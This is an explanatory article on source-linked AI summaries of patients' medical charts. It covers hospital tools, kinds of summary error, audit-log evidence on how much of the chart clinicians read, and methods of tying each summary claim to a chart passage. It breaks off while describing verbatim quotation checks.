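# Source-linked AI summaries of medical records and the cost of checking them

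## What is a source-linked chart summary, and who is supposed to check it?

A source-linked chart summary is a short account of a patient's medical record in which each statement links to the passage meant to support it. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, writes the text. Many American hospitals now give clinicians summarizing tools, though not all of them include links. Several are built into the software that doctors use all day.

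A patient's record, which clinicians usually call the chart, is everything stored about the patient in the electronic health record: notes from visits and hospital stays, laboratory values, reports on scans and biopsies, medication orders, and documents sent by other hospitals or scanned in. Jeffrey Ferranti, chief digital officer of Duke Health in North Carolina, told Becker's Hospital Review that a record can run to thousands of pages. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes patient timelines at Stanford as long as 20 million tokens, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

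Clinicians rely on the chart most when the patient is new to them. Trang (2026) reported in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records* that Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, goes through his patients' charts the day before their 30-minute appointments to work out why they are coming. He has to move between tabs for earlier visits, laboratory tests, imaging and scanned papers from other hospitals. Clinicians have the same need when they admit a patient to a ward. Stanford's Michael Pfeffer told This Week Health that for a first admission it helps to "dive into the record".

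In a consultation, one doctor asks another for an opinion, and that opinion can depend on one old document. Shah and colleagues describe a lymph node biopsy that showed cancer, but almost 70 stains had not determined the type. ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about a patient's chart in a chat window, found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford. After skin pathologists saw the case, the doctors reached a definitive answer. This is one pilot user's story, and the developers chose to publish it, but it explains the tool's appeal.

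### From chart to summary

A language model has no information about a particular patient until other software supplies it. For ChatEHR, Stanford's engineers first used a database that updated overnight, then switched to live data because clinicians need current values, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025). A user picks the kinds of data and the time range, and the software puts that part of the chart into the model's context window, the text the model can process at once. If the selection is too long, the software splits it, sends the pieces to the model in parallel and combines the answers. The model's standing instructions are to use only facts that appear in the notes.

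Duke's tool, Scout, searches instead. Gao, Balu and colleagues explain in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* that one model plans the task, calls on helper programs to find the relevant notes, laboratory values and reports, and writes a cited answer from what they return. Either way, the result is normally an abstractive summary, written in new words, rather than an extractive one, made up of passages copied from the source.

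Both tools can leave out part of the chart before the model writes anything. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out Scout's option to search a patient's whole history and replaced it with a two-year window (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). A document from outside the chosen window cannot reach the model, though a later note within the window may repeat its contents.

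Summaries are clinicians' most common request. They made up 40% of the 80,465 tasks that Yeh and colleagues counted at Duke over 11 months, and about 30% of queries at Stanford. Most ChatEHR answers arrive in under 20 seconds, and the median Scout answer takes about 40 seconds.

### Three ways to be wrong

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 whom a surgeon is about to see about a knee replacement. The software produces this:

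1. An echocardiogram in March showed normal heart function.
2. She had her gallbladder removed in 2014.
3. Her latest hemoglobin was 13.1 g/dL.
4. She takes metformin and lisinopril.

A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false on its own. The line about her medicines contains two claims, because she might take metformin but not lisinopril. A source link, or citation, connects a statement in the summary to the chart passage offered as evidence for it. The link beside the echocardiogram line would open the March report, which describes normal heart function, so the claim is correct.

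Her chart doesn't mention a gallbladder operation, so the summary's mention of one is a hallucination, a claim with no support in the chart. The summary also gives her hemoglobin as 13.1, but the chart has a result of 10.1 from last week. This is an inaccuracy, a claim that the chart contradicts. A hemoglobin of 10.1 means she is anemic, which a surgeon would want to know before an operation that involves blood loss. Hallucinations and inaccuracies are together called unsupported claims.

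Both claims about her medicines are true. But according to a scanned letter in her chart, a doctor at another hospital started her on apixaban, a blood thinner, three weeks ago. The summary leaves this out. An omission is clinically relevant information that is in the chart but missing from the summary. This one could lead a surgeon to operate without knowing that she bleeds more easily.

Researchers divide errors in much the same way, though they differ on some cases. Shah and colleagues also separate hallucinations from inaccuracies, and they instruct the model that sorts the errors to count it as an inaccuracy when a "probable" diagnosis in the chart becomes a definite one in the summary. *Dual-stage and Lightweight Patient Chart Summarization for Emergency Physicians* (2025) sorts claims into supported, contradicted and not found, then penalizes contradicted claims heavily and treats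 the ones not found as neutral. That weighting seems too lenient on hallucinations, because an invented allergy can change a prescription just as a wrong laboratory value can.

These definitions compare the summary with the chart, not with the patient's actual medical history. Even if the woman with the bad knee did have her gallbladder removed in 2014, at a hospital that never sent the paperwork, the claim would still count as a hallucination because nothing in her chart supported it.

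A good summary leaves out nearly everything in the chart, so checking for omissions also requires someone to judge which ones matter. In a small study for *CARE* (2026), a proposed safety layer for medical summaries, three clinicians read each source document beside its summary and marked the sentences they considered important but missing.

Shah and colleagues used a language model to grade ChatEHR summaries and estimated that the average summary in late 2025 contained more than two unsupported claims, most of them inaccuracies.

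### The tools in use by late 2026

Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records, has the most heavily used product. Epic says clinicians use its Insights feature, which summarizes a chart before a visit, over 16 million times a month. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026) reported that use in February was three times that of the previous November. Neither that article nor an Epic spokesperson's statement to Trang mentions source links.

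Scout has the most fully documented links. Each claim carries citations, and selecting one opens an "evidence card" with the note or data point behind it. Penn's Chart Hero is similar. Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* describes it as an assistant inside Epic that searches notes, images and scanned documents and links its citations to the data. It was still in testing in January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Penn Medicine develops AI tool to streamline EHR data retrieval* (2026) reported 30 clinicians using it early that month, and Trang reported about 70 near the end.

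ChatEHR is the exception among the hospital-built tools. Some early users expected citations and did not get them. In February 2026, Shah and colleagues listed automatic links to the exact location of each fact among their planned improvements. The developers' own page, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, includes usage figures for July but doesn't mention the links. A ChatEHR user who doubts a statement therefore apparently has to find the source passage themselves.

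The newest of these products is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI makes for medical organizations. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (September 1, 2026) announced a connection to Epic through which ChatGPT summarizes a patient's record and "points back to supporting chart information". The announcement does not specify whether every statement gets its own link. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection can read charts but not change them, and each clinician signs in with an Epic account and sees only what that account already allows.

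| Tool | Who may use it | Reported use | Source links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Insights | Clinicians at health systems that run the feature | Over 16 million uses a month, per Epic | Not mentioned by TechTarget or Trang |
| ChatEHR (Stanford) | About 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar), after a training video | Over 3,400 active users in July 2026, per Shah Lab | Planned as of February 2026 |
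| Scout (Duke) | Holders of 8,306 eligible accounts, mostly physicians and advanced practice providers, after a course of about 11 minutes | 2,635 users by August 6, 2026, per Yeh and colleagues | On every claim |
| Chart Hero (Penn) | Invited testers | About 70 clinicians in January 2026, per Trang | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare with Epic | Staff of organizations with an approved workspace; no individual accounts | UCSF Health is a pilot partner, per OpenAI | Yes, in a form OpenAI does not specify |

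Other vendors sell linked summaries. Elation Health, which makes records software for primary care, uses Anthropic's Claude to write chart summaries with citations to the chart, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Elation Health embeds Anthropic's Claude into EHR to power chart summaries* (2026). Oracle's documentation describes an agent that answers questions, such as whether a patient has ever had a rash from penicillin, with links to its sources.

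### Who checks

Stanford, Duke and OpenAI all leave the checking to the clinician who uses the summary. Stanford stresses in its training video that clinicians need to verify the output before basing a decision on it. At Duke, Ferranti says the treating clinician must "validate the information you're getting from Scout". OpenAI's help page makes clinicians responsible for "reviewing the underlying record". At Penn, Yevgeniy Gitelman, who heads custom software at the health system's innovation center, told Trang he did not know when he would feel comfortable telling people they could stop double-checking.

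Duke does some checking centrally, but little of it covers ordinary requests. Users can save a prompt for reuse as a "SmartTask", which must pass tests before anyone else can use it. A trial by up to about five users requires a success rate above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patient cases. Once approved for everyone, a SmartTask undergoes continuing automated fact-checks and audits by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. By early August 2026, users had saved 752 SmartTasks, two of which had been approved for everyone. SmartTasks of every kind accounted for only 19% of clinicians' requests to Scout. For the rest, whoever typed the request was responsible for checking the output.

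Checking a summary also takes a clinician. In April 2026, Duke staff testing a discharge summary prompt found that the model sometimes misread written dose instructions and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues say that only reviewers familiar with the conventions of clinical documentation could spot the mistake. Duke then had the software copy medication details word for word and barred it from calculating doses.

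Gao and colleagues observe that tools like theirs shift clinical work from gathering and condensing information to verifying it. The time and attention this takes is the verification cost, and in the invented summary it varies widely from error to error. The wrong hemoglobin takes one click to catch, if the link opens the right result and the surgeon looks at the number. The gallbladder operation is harder to catch. A link to an irrelevant note would expose the error, but without a link the surgeon would have to search the whole chart to establish that no document mentions the operation. The summary omits the apixaban, so there is nothing to click on, and the surgeon finds it only by coming across the scanned letter.

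So the rule that the clinician must verify the summary can mean two different amounts of work. If it means opening the link behind each statement, the surgeon has five claims to check and can finish before the patient sits down, but still won't know about the blood thinner. If it means reviewing the underlying record, as OpenAI words it, the surgeon has to read the chart, and the summary saves no reading.

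## How much of the record do clinicians read without AI?

Before hospitals had summarizing software, the surgeon in the invented example might not have read her patient's whole chart. She might have opened only the referral letter and the last clinic note before seeing the patient. A summary with a mistake in it would then be replacing those two documents, and comparing it with reading the whole chart would be too strict a standard.

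Most of the evidence on what clinicians read comes from audit logs, in which the electronic health record automatically stores what each user did and when. Hospitals originally kept the logs for security and compliance, and researchers later began using them to study clinical work.

### What an audit log can show

*Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery* (Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson, 2026) gives the example of an emergency physician who opens a scan of a patient's blood vessels six minutes after a stroke alert. The log records this as a single row, which may include the time, the doctor's identity and role, the patient, the action, the item and the workstation, but not the reason. Researchers have to infer from neighboring rows whether this was ordinary review or a sign that the team had failed to coordinate.

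A log entry showing that a doctor opened a note doesn't show that the doctor read it. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualizing Machine Learning for Dynamic Information Retrieval of Electronic Health Record Notes*, acknowledge that a doctor may open a note, glance at it and discard it, but they still treat an opening as a sign of relevance because doctors open so few of the notes available to them. Some clicks are accidents, and *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views* acknowledges that its log data cannot separate those from deliberate ones.

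Logs also miss some reading. Emergency doctors follow test results on the trackboard, a screen that covers all their current patients, and the log cannot measure the time they spend there, according to *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians*. Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* that their log data may not capture everything a doctor sees on summary screens and leaves out separate imaging systems.

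An access log is better evidence that a clinician didn't read a note than that they did, because a clinician who opened a note may have studied every line or closed it after two seconds. Even a clinician who never opened the note may have read the same sentences copied into a later one. Researchers in this field often write "read" when their logs show only that a note was opened.

### Which notes clinicians open

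The best-known count comes from *Use of electronic clinical documentation* (Hripcsak, Vawdrey and colleagues, 2011), which analyzed the logs of everyone who wrote or viewed notes at one urban academic medical center. It found that 16% of notes were never read by anyone. The share unread by other staff was 38% for nurses' notes, 16% for notes by attendings (the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care) and 8% for notes by residents (doctors in specialist training). Viewing fell quickly as notes aged, though staff still opened some after two years. The researchers did not watch anyone at work, so they had no independent check on what the log entries meant.

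Notes on patients currently in the hospital are read much more. Payne, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, tracked who read 250 daily notes from the general medicine wards of two University of Washington hospitals, for admissions between July 2016 and June 2017. Each note drew 16.1 views on average, from nurses, doctors, administrators and others. The team left out views by the patient's own doctors, assuming they were busy writing the next note. Notes signed before noon drew considerably more views than notes signed later. Some notes may still have gone unopened, and these findings don't apply to a note from four years ago.

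The closest thing to a follow-up study in the outpatient clinic is by Chen and colleagues, who examined 9,775 follow-up visits to 21 eye doctors at Oregon Health & Science University between 2015 and 2017. They counted the earlier notes that anyone opened from three days before each visit until three days after staff closed it. The doctors opened a median of one note per visit, and on average 2.6% of those available. In 51.6% of visits, they opened no earlier note from the eye clinic. They opened the most recent one more often than any other, but in only 29.9% of visits.

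Leaving old notes unopened doesn't make these doctors careless, as Chen and colleagues point out. Many eye clinic templates pull current data into the new note automatically, so a doctor can see last year's measurements without opening last year's note. The study also excluded new patients, and a doctor who has followed someone's glaucoma for years remembers a lot. The figures are therefore probably a poor guide to first appointments.

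Jiang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning to predict notes for chart review in the oncology setting*, used two months of logs on 1,800 patients at a large urban academic medical center. For each interval between one oncology note and the next, they labeled every available note as read or unread. Although cancer patients have long charts and many doctors, only about 3.9% of the labels were "read" (66,762, against 1,648,068 unread). An old note counts as unread again in every interval in which nobody opens it, so the share of notes opened at least once must be higher. Clinicians favored notes written since the last oncology visit, but a sizable part of what they opened was older than the ten most recent documents.

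Jiang, Shen and colleagues logged 6,514 emergency department visits over two months. The care team opened an average of eight notes per visit, at an average of 626 words each, or about 5,000 words if they read every note in full. They often reopened notes.

### Who does the reading

A surgeon who hasn't opened a chart may still know what is in it because someone else on the team has read it. At the Oregon eye clinic, technicians and other support staff opened a median of two notes per visit, twice as many as the doctors. Of all the notes opened there, 38.9% were opened only by support staff and 20.1% only by the doctor. The staff usually start the visit note from their own reading, and the doctor then edits it. In effect, the doctor was already working from a colleague's summary, and the colleague's choices about what to include were mostly not recorded.

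How much of the record clinicians read also depends on their job. Jiang, Shen and colleagues describe a patient who came to the emergency department with left hip pain. The emergency resident who wrote the notes opened only the latest orthopedics note. Later in the same visit, an orthopedics resident opened that note, older orthopedics notes, and notes from hospital medicine, nursing and primary care.

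Clinicians can disagree about which notes are worth reading. In the oncology study, two clinicians judged the notes that the software had selected for the same patient. One found a series of cardiology notes relevant because each added something new, while the other found them repetitive.

### How long the chart has become

Clinicians don't have time to read most long charts. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured the notes on file when adults arrived at the emergency departments of an academic health system in Wisconsin, over 730,968 visits between 2006 and January 2023. In 2006, when the electronic record was new, the median patient had 5 notes with 1,735 words. In 2022 the median was 359 notes with 58,662 words. Nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. In the last 13 months of the study, 6.42% of visits were by patients with no notes.

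At 250 words a minute, the median chart of 2022 would take almost four hours to read. The full chart would take longer, because Patterson and colleagues left out laboratory, radiology and procedure reports and everything from other hospitals. They would not have counted the scanned letter about apixaban in the invented chart.

Much of this text is repeated. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all 104 million notes that Penn Medicine staff wrote from 2015 to 2020. Their program marked any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record, which came to 50.1% of all words. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes, and it approached 60% in the largest records. A little over half of the repeated text came from the same author's earlier notes, and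 the rest came from other people's. The program could not detect paraphrase, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

The median Penn record had 4,285 words, about a fourteenth of the Wisconsin figure. But Steinkamp and colleagues counted six years of notes on every adult patient, including people who came once, while Patterson and colleagues counted everything on file for people who went to an emergency department, many of them old or chronically ill. A typical patient's chart is fairly short, but the patients hospital doctors see most often have long ones.

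Copying helps a hurried reader because the latest note repeats much of what came before, but it also spreads mistakes and outdated statements. Payne and colleagues found that a typical daily note was 66% similar to the previous day's. A physician compared 88 pairs of consecutive notes and found copied text that posed some risk in 23 of them, though the risk was minimal in most cases. In one pair, the later note still listed a plan to obtain an MRI scan that the patient had had the day before, although the result appeared elsewhere in the same note.

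### Minutes per patient

*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 clinicians at NYU Langone Health's outpatient practices in New York spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit on chart review before they started using AI summaries. The figure comes from Epic's usage data for 8,345 visits between August and October 2024. The six slowest reviewers averaged 5 minutes 58 seconds, and the other eleven averaged 1 minute 57 seconds. All 17 had volunteered, and the researchers had picked people who had joined digital projects before, so the figures may not hold for other staff.

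At 250 words a minute, a clinician can read about 840 words in 3 minutes 22 seconds. The average hospital progress note in Payne and colleagues' sample had 886 words. This is a rough comparison, because clinic notes may well be shorter and clinicians don't read every line.

Emergency doctors have even less time to read the record. Patterson and colleagues point out that a doctor who takes three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, which must cover the interview, examination, treatment, orders, calls to specialists and discharge instructions. They estimate that the doctor spends a few minutes at most on a chart biopsy, the clinicians' term for looking through the chart. Hripcsak and colleagues found that users spent between 7 and 56 minutes a day viewing notes, and that physicians spent less than 90 minutes a day reading and writing them combined.

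Measuring how long a complete reading takes requires a laboratory study, such as *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025). Seven British general practitioners wrote 70 simulated patient records, each with a list of conditions and medicines and the ten most recent consultations. Each record then went to a different doctor in the group, who summarized it in about 100 words and noted how long the reading took. The median time to read and take in a record, excluding writing the summary, was 7 minutes 8 seconds, with a range of 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes.

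The median of seven minutes is 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment in British general practice. It comes from small, tidy records without hundreds of duplicate notes, read by doctors who had been told to summarize them. The doctors all co-authored the study, and one recorded no times. The times also varied so widely that the median is a weak guide to any single patient. Still, it is about twice as long as the New York clinicians spent on a real chart.

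### Three baselines for judging an error

These studies suggest that a clinician who receives a summary might otherwise have read the full record, skimmed it, or not opened it.

Clinicians can realistically read the full record when the chart is short, like the simulated ones, or when they are specialists with time to prepare. The emergency department logs suggest skimming, with eight notes opened out of what may be several hundred. Doctors also commonly leave at least part of the record unopened. In half of the eye clinic visits, for example, the doctor opened no earlier eye clinic note. A doctor can do all three with the same chart, reading last week's note closely, skimming last year's and never reaching the ones from 2014.

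The baseline changes what each mistake costs. Here are the errors from the summary of the knee patient again, set against what the surgeon would have known without it:

| Error in the summary | She would have read the whole chart | She would have skimmed recent notes and results | She would not have opened the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin of 13.1 (the chart has 10.1) | She loses the right value | She probably loses the right value, which is a week old | She goes from no value to a wrong one |
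| Gallbladder operation that the chart never mentions | She gains a false belief that a full reading would have prevented | She gains a false belief that recent notes may not correct | She gains a false belief and has read nothing that could raise a doubt |
| No mention of apixaban | She loses a warning | She loses the warning only if she would have opened the scanned letter | She loses nothing that she would have found in the chart |

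Omissions from a summary do the most harm when the clinician would otherwise have read the whole record. If she would not have opened the chart, an omission leaves her about where she was, and every correct statement in the summary is a gain. But unsupported claims can mislead her however much she would have read, and she is least likely to notice them when she knows nothing else about the patient.

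A surgeon who hasn't looked at the chart knows that she hasn't and will presumably ask the patient about medicines, but she may not ask if she has a fluent summary that lists them. At NYU Langone, one summary stated that a patient was not on anticoagulants (blood thinners such as apixaban) when the patient was. This error is worse than leaving anticoagulants out, because a surgeon who reads it may see no need to ask about them.

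A full reading is not a perfect standard either. In the British study, doctors who had not seen a record before rated two summaries of it, one by a doctor and one by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, without being told who wrote them. They pointed out 12 inaccuracies in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's, and they rated GPT-4 better at not leaving out important information. The records were short, and the doctors who summarized them had read every one before writing.

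The baselines also limit how much checking a clinician can do before the tool takes more time than it saves. A doctor who used to spend seven minutes on the record could spend several of them opening links, but one who spent two has very little time to spare, and for a chart she would never have opened, any checking is extra work. The baseline varies even within one health system, as among the 17 clinicians in New York, where the slower group spent three times as long per visit as the faster one.

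Summaries can also reduce how much of the record clinicians read. Five of the 22 clinicians who tried the tool at NYU Langone said that they sometimes skipped full-length notes because of it. In those cases the summary replaced the note, and the person most likely to catch a mistake in the summary had not read the original.

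## How is a statement tied to a passage in the chart?

A clinician who reads a summary instead of the notes can use a source link to open the original note, provided the link leads to the right passage. Software creates these links while writing the summary or afterwards, and its method determines which mistakes a clinician can find by following them. The simplest case is a summary made of sentences the software copied from the chart.

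### Copying or rewriting

The software builds an extractive summary by copying sentences from the notes, and it can record where each one came from. The summary therefore can't include an operation that no note mentions. A copied sentence can still mislead if it loses its context. If the knee patient's chart has the line "Stroke at 62" under the heading "Mother" and the software copies the line without the heading, the surgeon will think that the patient herself has had a stroke.

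Copied text also tends to read badly. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, built software that assembles a discharge summary (the account of a hospital stay that doctors write when the patient leaves) entirely from sentences in earlier notes. One of their examples, for a 47-year-old man with a stroke, opens with the filing time and the names of the note's editor and cosigner. It includes a plan to admit him to the stroke service, although he left before the senior stroke doctor could see him. It mentions his departure only in a fragment among the filing details, where a reader could easily miss it. A doctor's own summary for him has the same plan in the same words, but it also states clearly that he left against medical advice and that nobody examined him before discharge.

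A clinical informatics fellow and a fourth-year medical student rated 133 of these summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 5 for correctness, 3.05 for readability, and 1 each for completeness, organization and preference for the generated summary. The perfect correctness score is unsurprising because every sentence is a copy. The low completeness score probably reflects this system more than copying in general, because the software discarded most sentences and its public dataset, MIMIC-III, holds only intensive care notes. Landes and colleagues did not have the raters score rewritten summaries of the same patients.

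An abstractive summary can condense ten notes about one heart condition into a single line. Because no note contains that line, the software has to find evidence for it. In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) tested two ways of answering patients' questions from hospital notes. They paired questions that patients had posted on a health forum with similar cases from public hospital records, and clinicians helped mark which sentences in each note were essential to the answer. One program copied the sentences most similar to the question, while three language models answered in their own words and cited sentences by number.

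On 100 test cases, the copying program scored 46.2 out of 100 for choosing the essential sentences, and the models scored between 42.4 and 51.8 when they worked from the whole excerpt. The models' answers were closer to the ones clinicians had written, scoring 31.9 to 33.8, while copying scored 30.3. These differences are small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. When Soni and Demner-Fushman compared the answers with the note's own sentences instead, copying scored 45.0 and no model exceeded 33.4. They attribute copying's higher score to scoring methods that reward shared words.

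The same bias affects other comparisons. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) compared automatic scores of faithfulness (agreement with the source) with human judgments of summaries for hospital patients with HIV. General-purpose scores tracked the human judgments well but depended too much on how much text the summary copied. Working outside medicine, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues had already warned in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) that a system can appear more faithful just by copying more. Their own system chose among candidate summaries. On two datasets, human raters found its output more faithful than the baseline's even though it copied less, so rewording the source doesn't have to make a summary less accurate.

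Training a model to copy more may not help either. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports that, in experiments on summaries of scientific papers, rewarding copied text and penalizing rewritten text improved faithfulness scores no more than other training choices did.

Hospitals can combine copied and rewritten text, as Duke does when its software copies medication details word for word into a rewritten discharge summary. The rewritten part still needs links to the chart, and developers have four main ways of making them.

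### Matching finished sentences to the chart

The software can write the summary first and look for the evidence afterwards. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a product of this kind from the New York company Abstractive Health. A clinician clicks on any sentence in the summary, and the original note opens beside it with one sentence highlighted. The software chooses that sentence in four steps:

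1. It converts the note to plain text and splits it into sentences, treating line breaks and bullet points as boundaries too.
2. A small language model turns each sentence, including the one from the summary, into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and every sentence in the note. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.
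4. It links the summary sentence to the highest-scoring one. If the score is at least 0.70, it classes the match as "verified", and otherwise as "unverified", although the clinician can still click on it.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. Each length in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in that embedding.

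Suppose the knee patient did have a stroke in 2016, but the summary reads "No history of stroke". To keep the arithmetic short, each sentence gets an invented embedding of four numbers, which measure how much it concerns stroke, past illness, negation and anything else. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning.

| Sentence | Stroke | Past illness | Negation | Other | Similarity to the summary sentence |
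|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: "No history of stroke" | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Note: "History of stroke" | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Note: "Denies chest pain" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Note: "Walks with a cane" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |

For "History of stroke", the top half of the formula is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 25. The lengths are about 5.39 and 5, and 25 divided by their product is 0.93. That is the highest score in the note and well above 0.70, so the software classes the statement as verified. But the statement is dangerously false, because the one word that differs between the two sentences reverses the meaning.

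The surgeon needs entailment, which means that if the passage is true, the claim must be true. Cosine similarity is a looser measure, roughly of whether two sentences are about the same thing. Parambath and colleagues publish no scores for negated sentences, so the real figure for this pair could be higher or lower. They set the 0.70 threshold through internal reviews by clinicians and acknowledge that they did not validate it statistically.

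The link still works in this example. A surgeon who clicks on "No history of stroke" sees "History of stroke" highlighted in the note and catches the mistake at once. The danger is using the score instead of clicking, for instance to decide which statements to skip.

Numbers raise the same difficulty. "Hemoglobin 13.1" and "Hemoglobin 10.1" are almost the same sentence, so a high score would be little help in deciding which value is right. The splitting step can also separate a negation from the words it applies to. If a note has "Denies:" on one line and "stroke" on the next, the software treats "stroke" as a sentence by itself.

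The method can also reject good evidence. Parambath and colleagues did not expand abbreviations before matching, and many doctors write "CVA" (cerebrovascular accident) for a stroke. A note with "CVA 2016" fully supports "She had a stroke in 2016", but the pair might score below 0.70 because the words differ.

Matching prevents broken links because the software can choose only sentences that exist. It may also catch the most obvious fabrications. If nothing in the note resembles "She had her gallbladder removed in 2014", the best score will probably be low, and the software will mark the statement as unverified.

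Similar software has produced loose matches on real notes. To train their system, Landes and colleagues matched sentences in doctors' discharge summaries to earlier notes, using graphs of each sentence's meaning. In one example they illustrate, a statement that the patient had coronary artery disease and had undergone bypass surgery was matched to the note sentence "Pre-cardiac catheterization assessment". Both concern the heart, but the note sentence is not evidence of a past bypass. The team did not check these matches by hand.

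Linking each statement to a single sentence fails when the statement relies on two notes. For example, the January and June values in "Creatinine rose from 0.9 in January to 1.6 in June" come from separate clinic notes (creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function). If the link opens the June note, the surgeon can confirm 1.6 but not 0.9, so she can't tell whether creatinine rose.

Parambath and colleagues avoid this by never combining notes in one sentence. Their software records which note each summary sentence came from and searches only that note for the source. If the summary includes both creatinine values, they appear in separate sentences, and the surgeon has to notice the rise herself. Even within one note, a summary sentence may draw on several source sentences, but the interface highlights only the best match.

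### Citing while writing

Developers can instead have the model cite its evidence as it writes, by using software to number the passages and instructing the model to put the relevant numbers after each sentence. A sentence can carry several numbers, so the creatinine line could cite both notes. Ordinary software can also check that every cited number exists. Soni and Demner-Fushman's program did something similar, sending the model automatic feedback for up to five attempts when citations were missing or badly formatted.

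A valid citation number can still point to a sentence that doesn't support the claim. In one of Soni and Demner-Fushman's cases, a patient's child asked why surgeons had operated on their father's aorta, the body's main artery. The note records that the aorta had ruptured and that his heart stopped twice during the operation. The generated answer begins correctly with the rupture, but ends by stating that surgeons operated to save his life after his heart had stopped twice during the operation, and it cites the sentence about the cardiac arrests. The answer presents an event during surgery as a reason for the surgery. A reader who only checks that the note mentions two cardiac arrests would miss the error.

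Each of the three models chose essential sentences somewhat more accurately when it wrote the answer first and added citations in a second step. The best of them, Meta's Llama 4, scored 51.8 this way and 50.0 when it cited as it wrote. Answering first mostly helped the models find more of the essential sentences, though they also cited more inessential ones.

Those scores measure whether the models cited the sentences that clinicians considered important, not whether each citation supports the statement beside it. A model that writes first and cites later might find a passage to support a sentence that it based on something else, and matching by embedding has the same weakness. The test also made the search easy because the note excerpts averaged only 381 words, while a summary of a real chart may have to draw on hundreds of notes.

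### Extracting facts before writing

A third approach reverses the order, with the software collecting the evidence before any summary sentence is written. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, call their version "extract-then-abstract". They designed it for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

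The team first listed what a doctor needs to know about such a patient, including earlier heart procedures, doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. For each patient, the software then took the latest discharge summary, admission note, clinic note and echocardiogram report. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read one note at a time and extracted any information on each item.

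The result is like a grid, with a row for each note and a column for each item on the list. Every entry includes the type and date of its note. GPT-4o then wrote the summary from the grid, with instructions to point out conflicts between notes and add the type and date of each source.

Claims that combine several notes are much easier to support this way. If the January and June notes each contribute a creatinine value, both entries already have dates before the model writes that the value rose. Conflicts are also easier to see, because two different ejection fractions end up in the same column. The model that writes the summary doesn't need to search for evidence afterwards, and it has less irrelevant text to mix up because it works from a short list of facts instead of several long notes.

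However, an error in the extraction step carries over into the summary. If GPT-4o records an ejection fraction of 35% where the note has 55%, the summary will repeat 35% beside an accurate reference to that note. The writing step can also introduce errors, by attaching the wrong date or dropping an entry. Anything the extraction step leaves out cannot reach the summary. Verma and colleagues excluded documents from other health systems, so their software would have missed the scanned letter about the knee patient's apixaban.

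Soni and Demner-Fushman found signs of this bottleneck. When their software selected evidence by cosine similarity before the models wrote anything, all three models did worse at citing essential sentences than when they saw the whole excerpt. Llama 4 cited 32.8% of the essential sentences, compared with 47.6% when it answered first. A language model working from a specialist's list may well select better than cosine similarity does, so this result is evidence against poor selection more than against collecting evidence first.

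Duke's Scout also gathers its evidence before it writes. Gao and colleagues explain that each of its helper programs keeps the identifier of every record it opens and passes that identifier on to the final answer. For a note, the software also marks the text it used, which then appears on the evidence card. The identifier comes from the record system, so a card for a laboratory value can open the actual result without the software comparing any sentences.

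Carrying identifiers through the process ensures that a citation built from them leads to a real record that Scout opened. The model can still attach the citation to the wrong claim or leave it off. When Duke staff manually checked 187 claims from five patients' outputs, they found two that were true but lacked an appropriate citation.

### Quoting word for word

The strictest method requires the model to supply an exact quotation with each claim. Software then looks for the quotation in the source by comparing characters, without using embeddings or a second language model. A quotation that isn't in the source fails the check.

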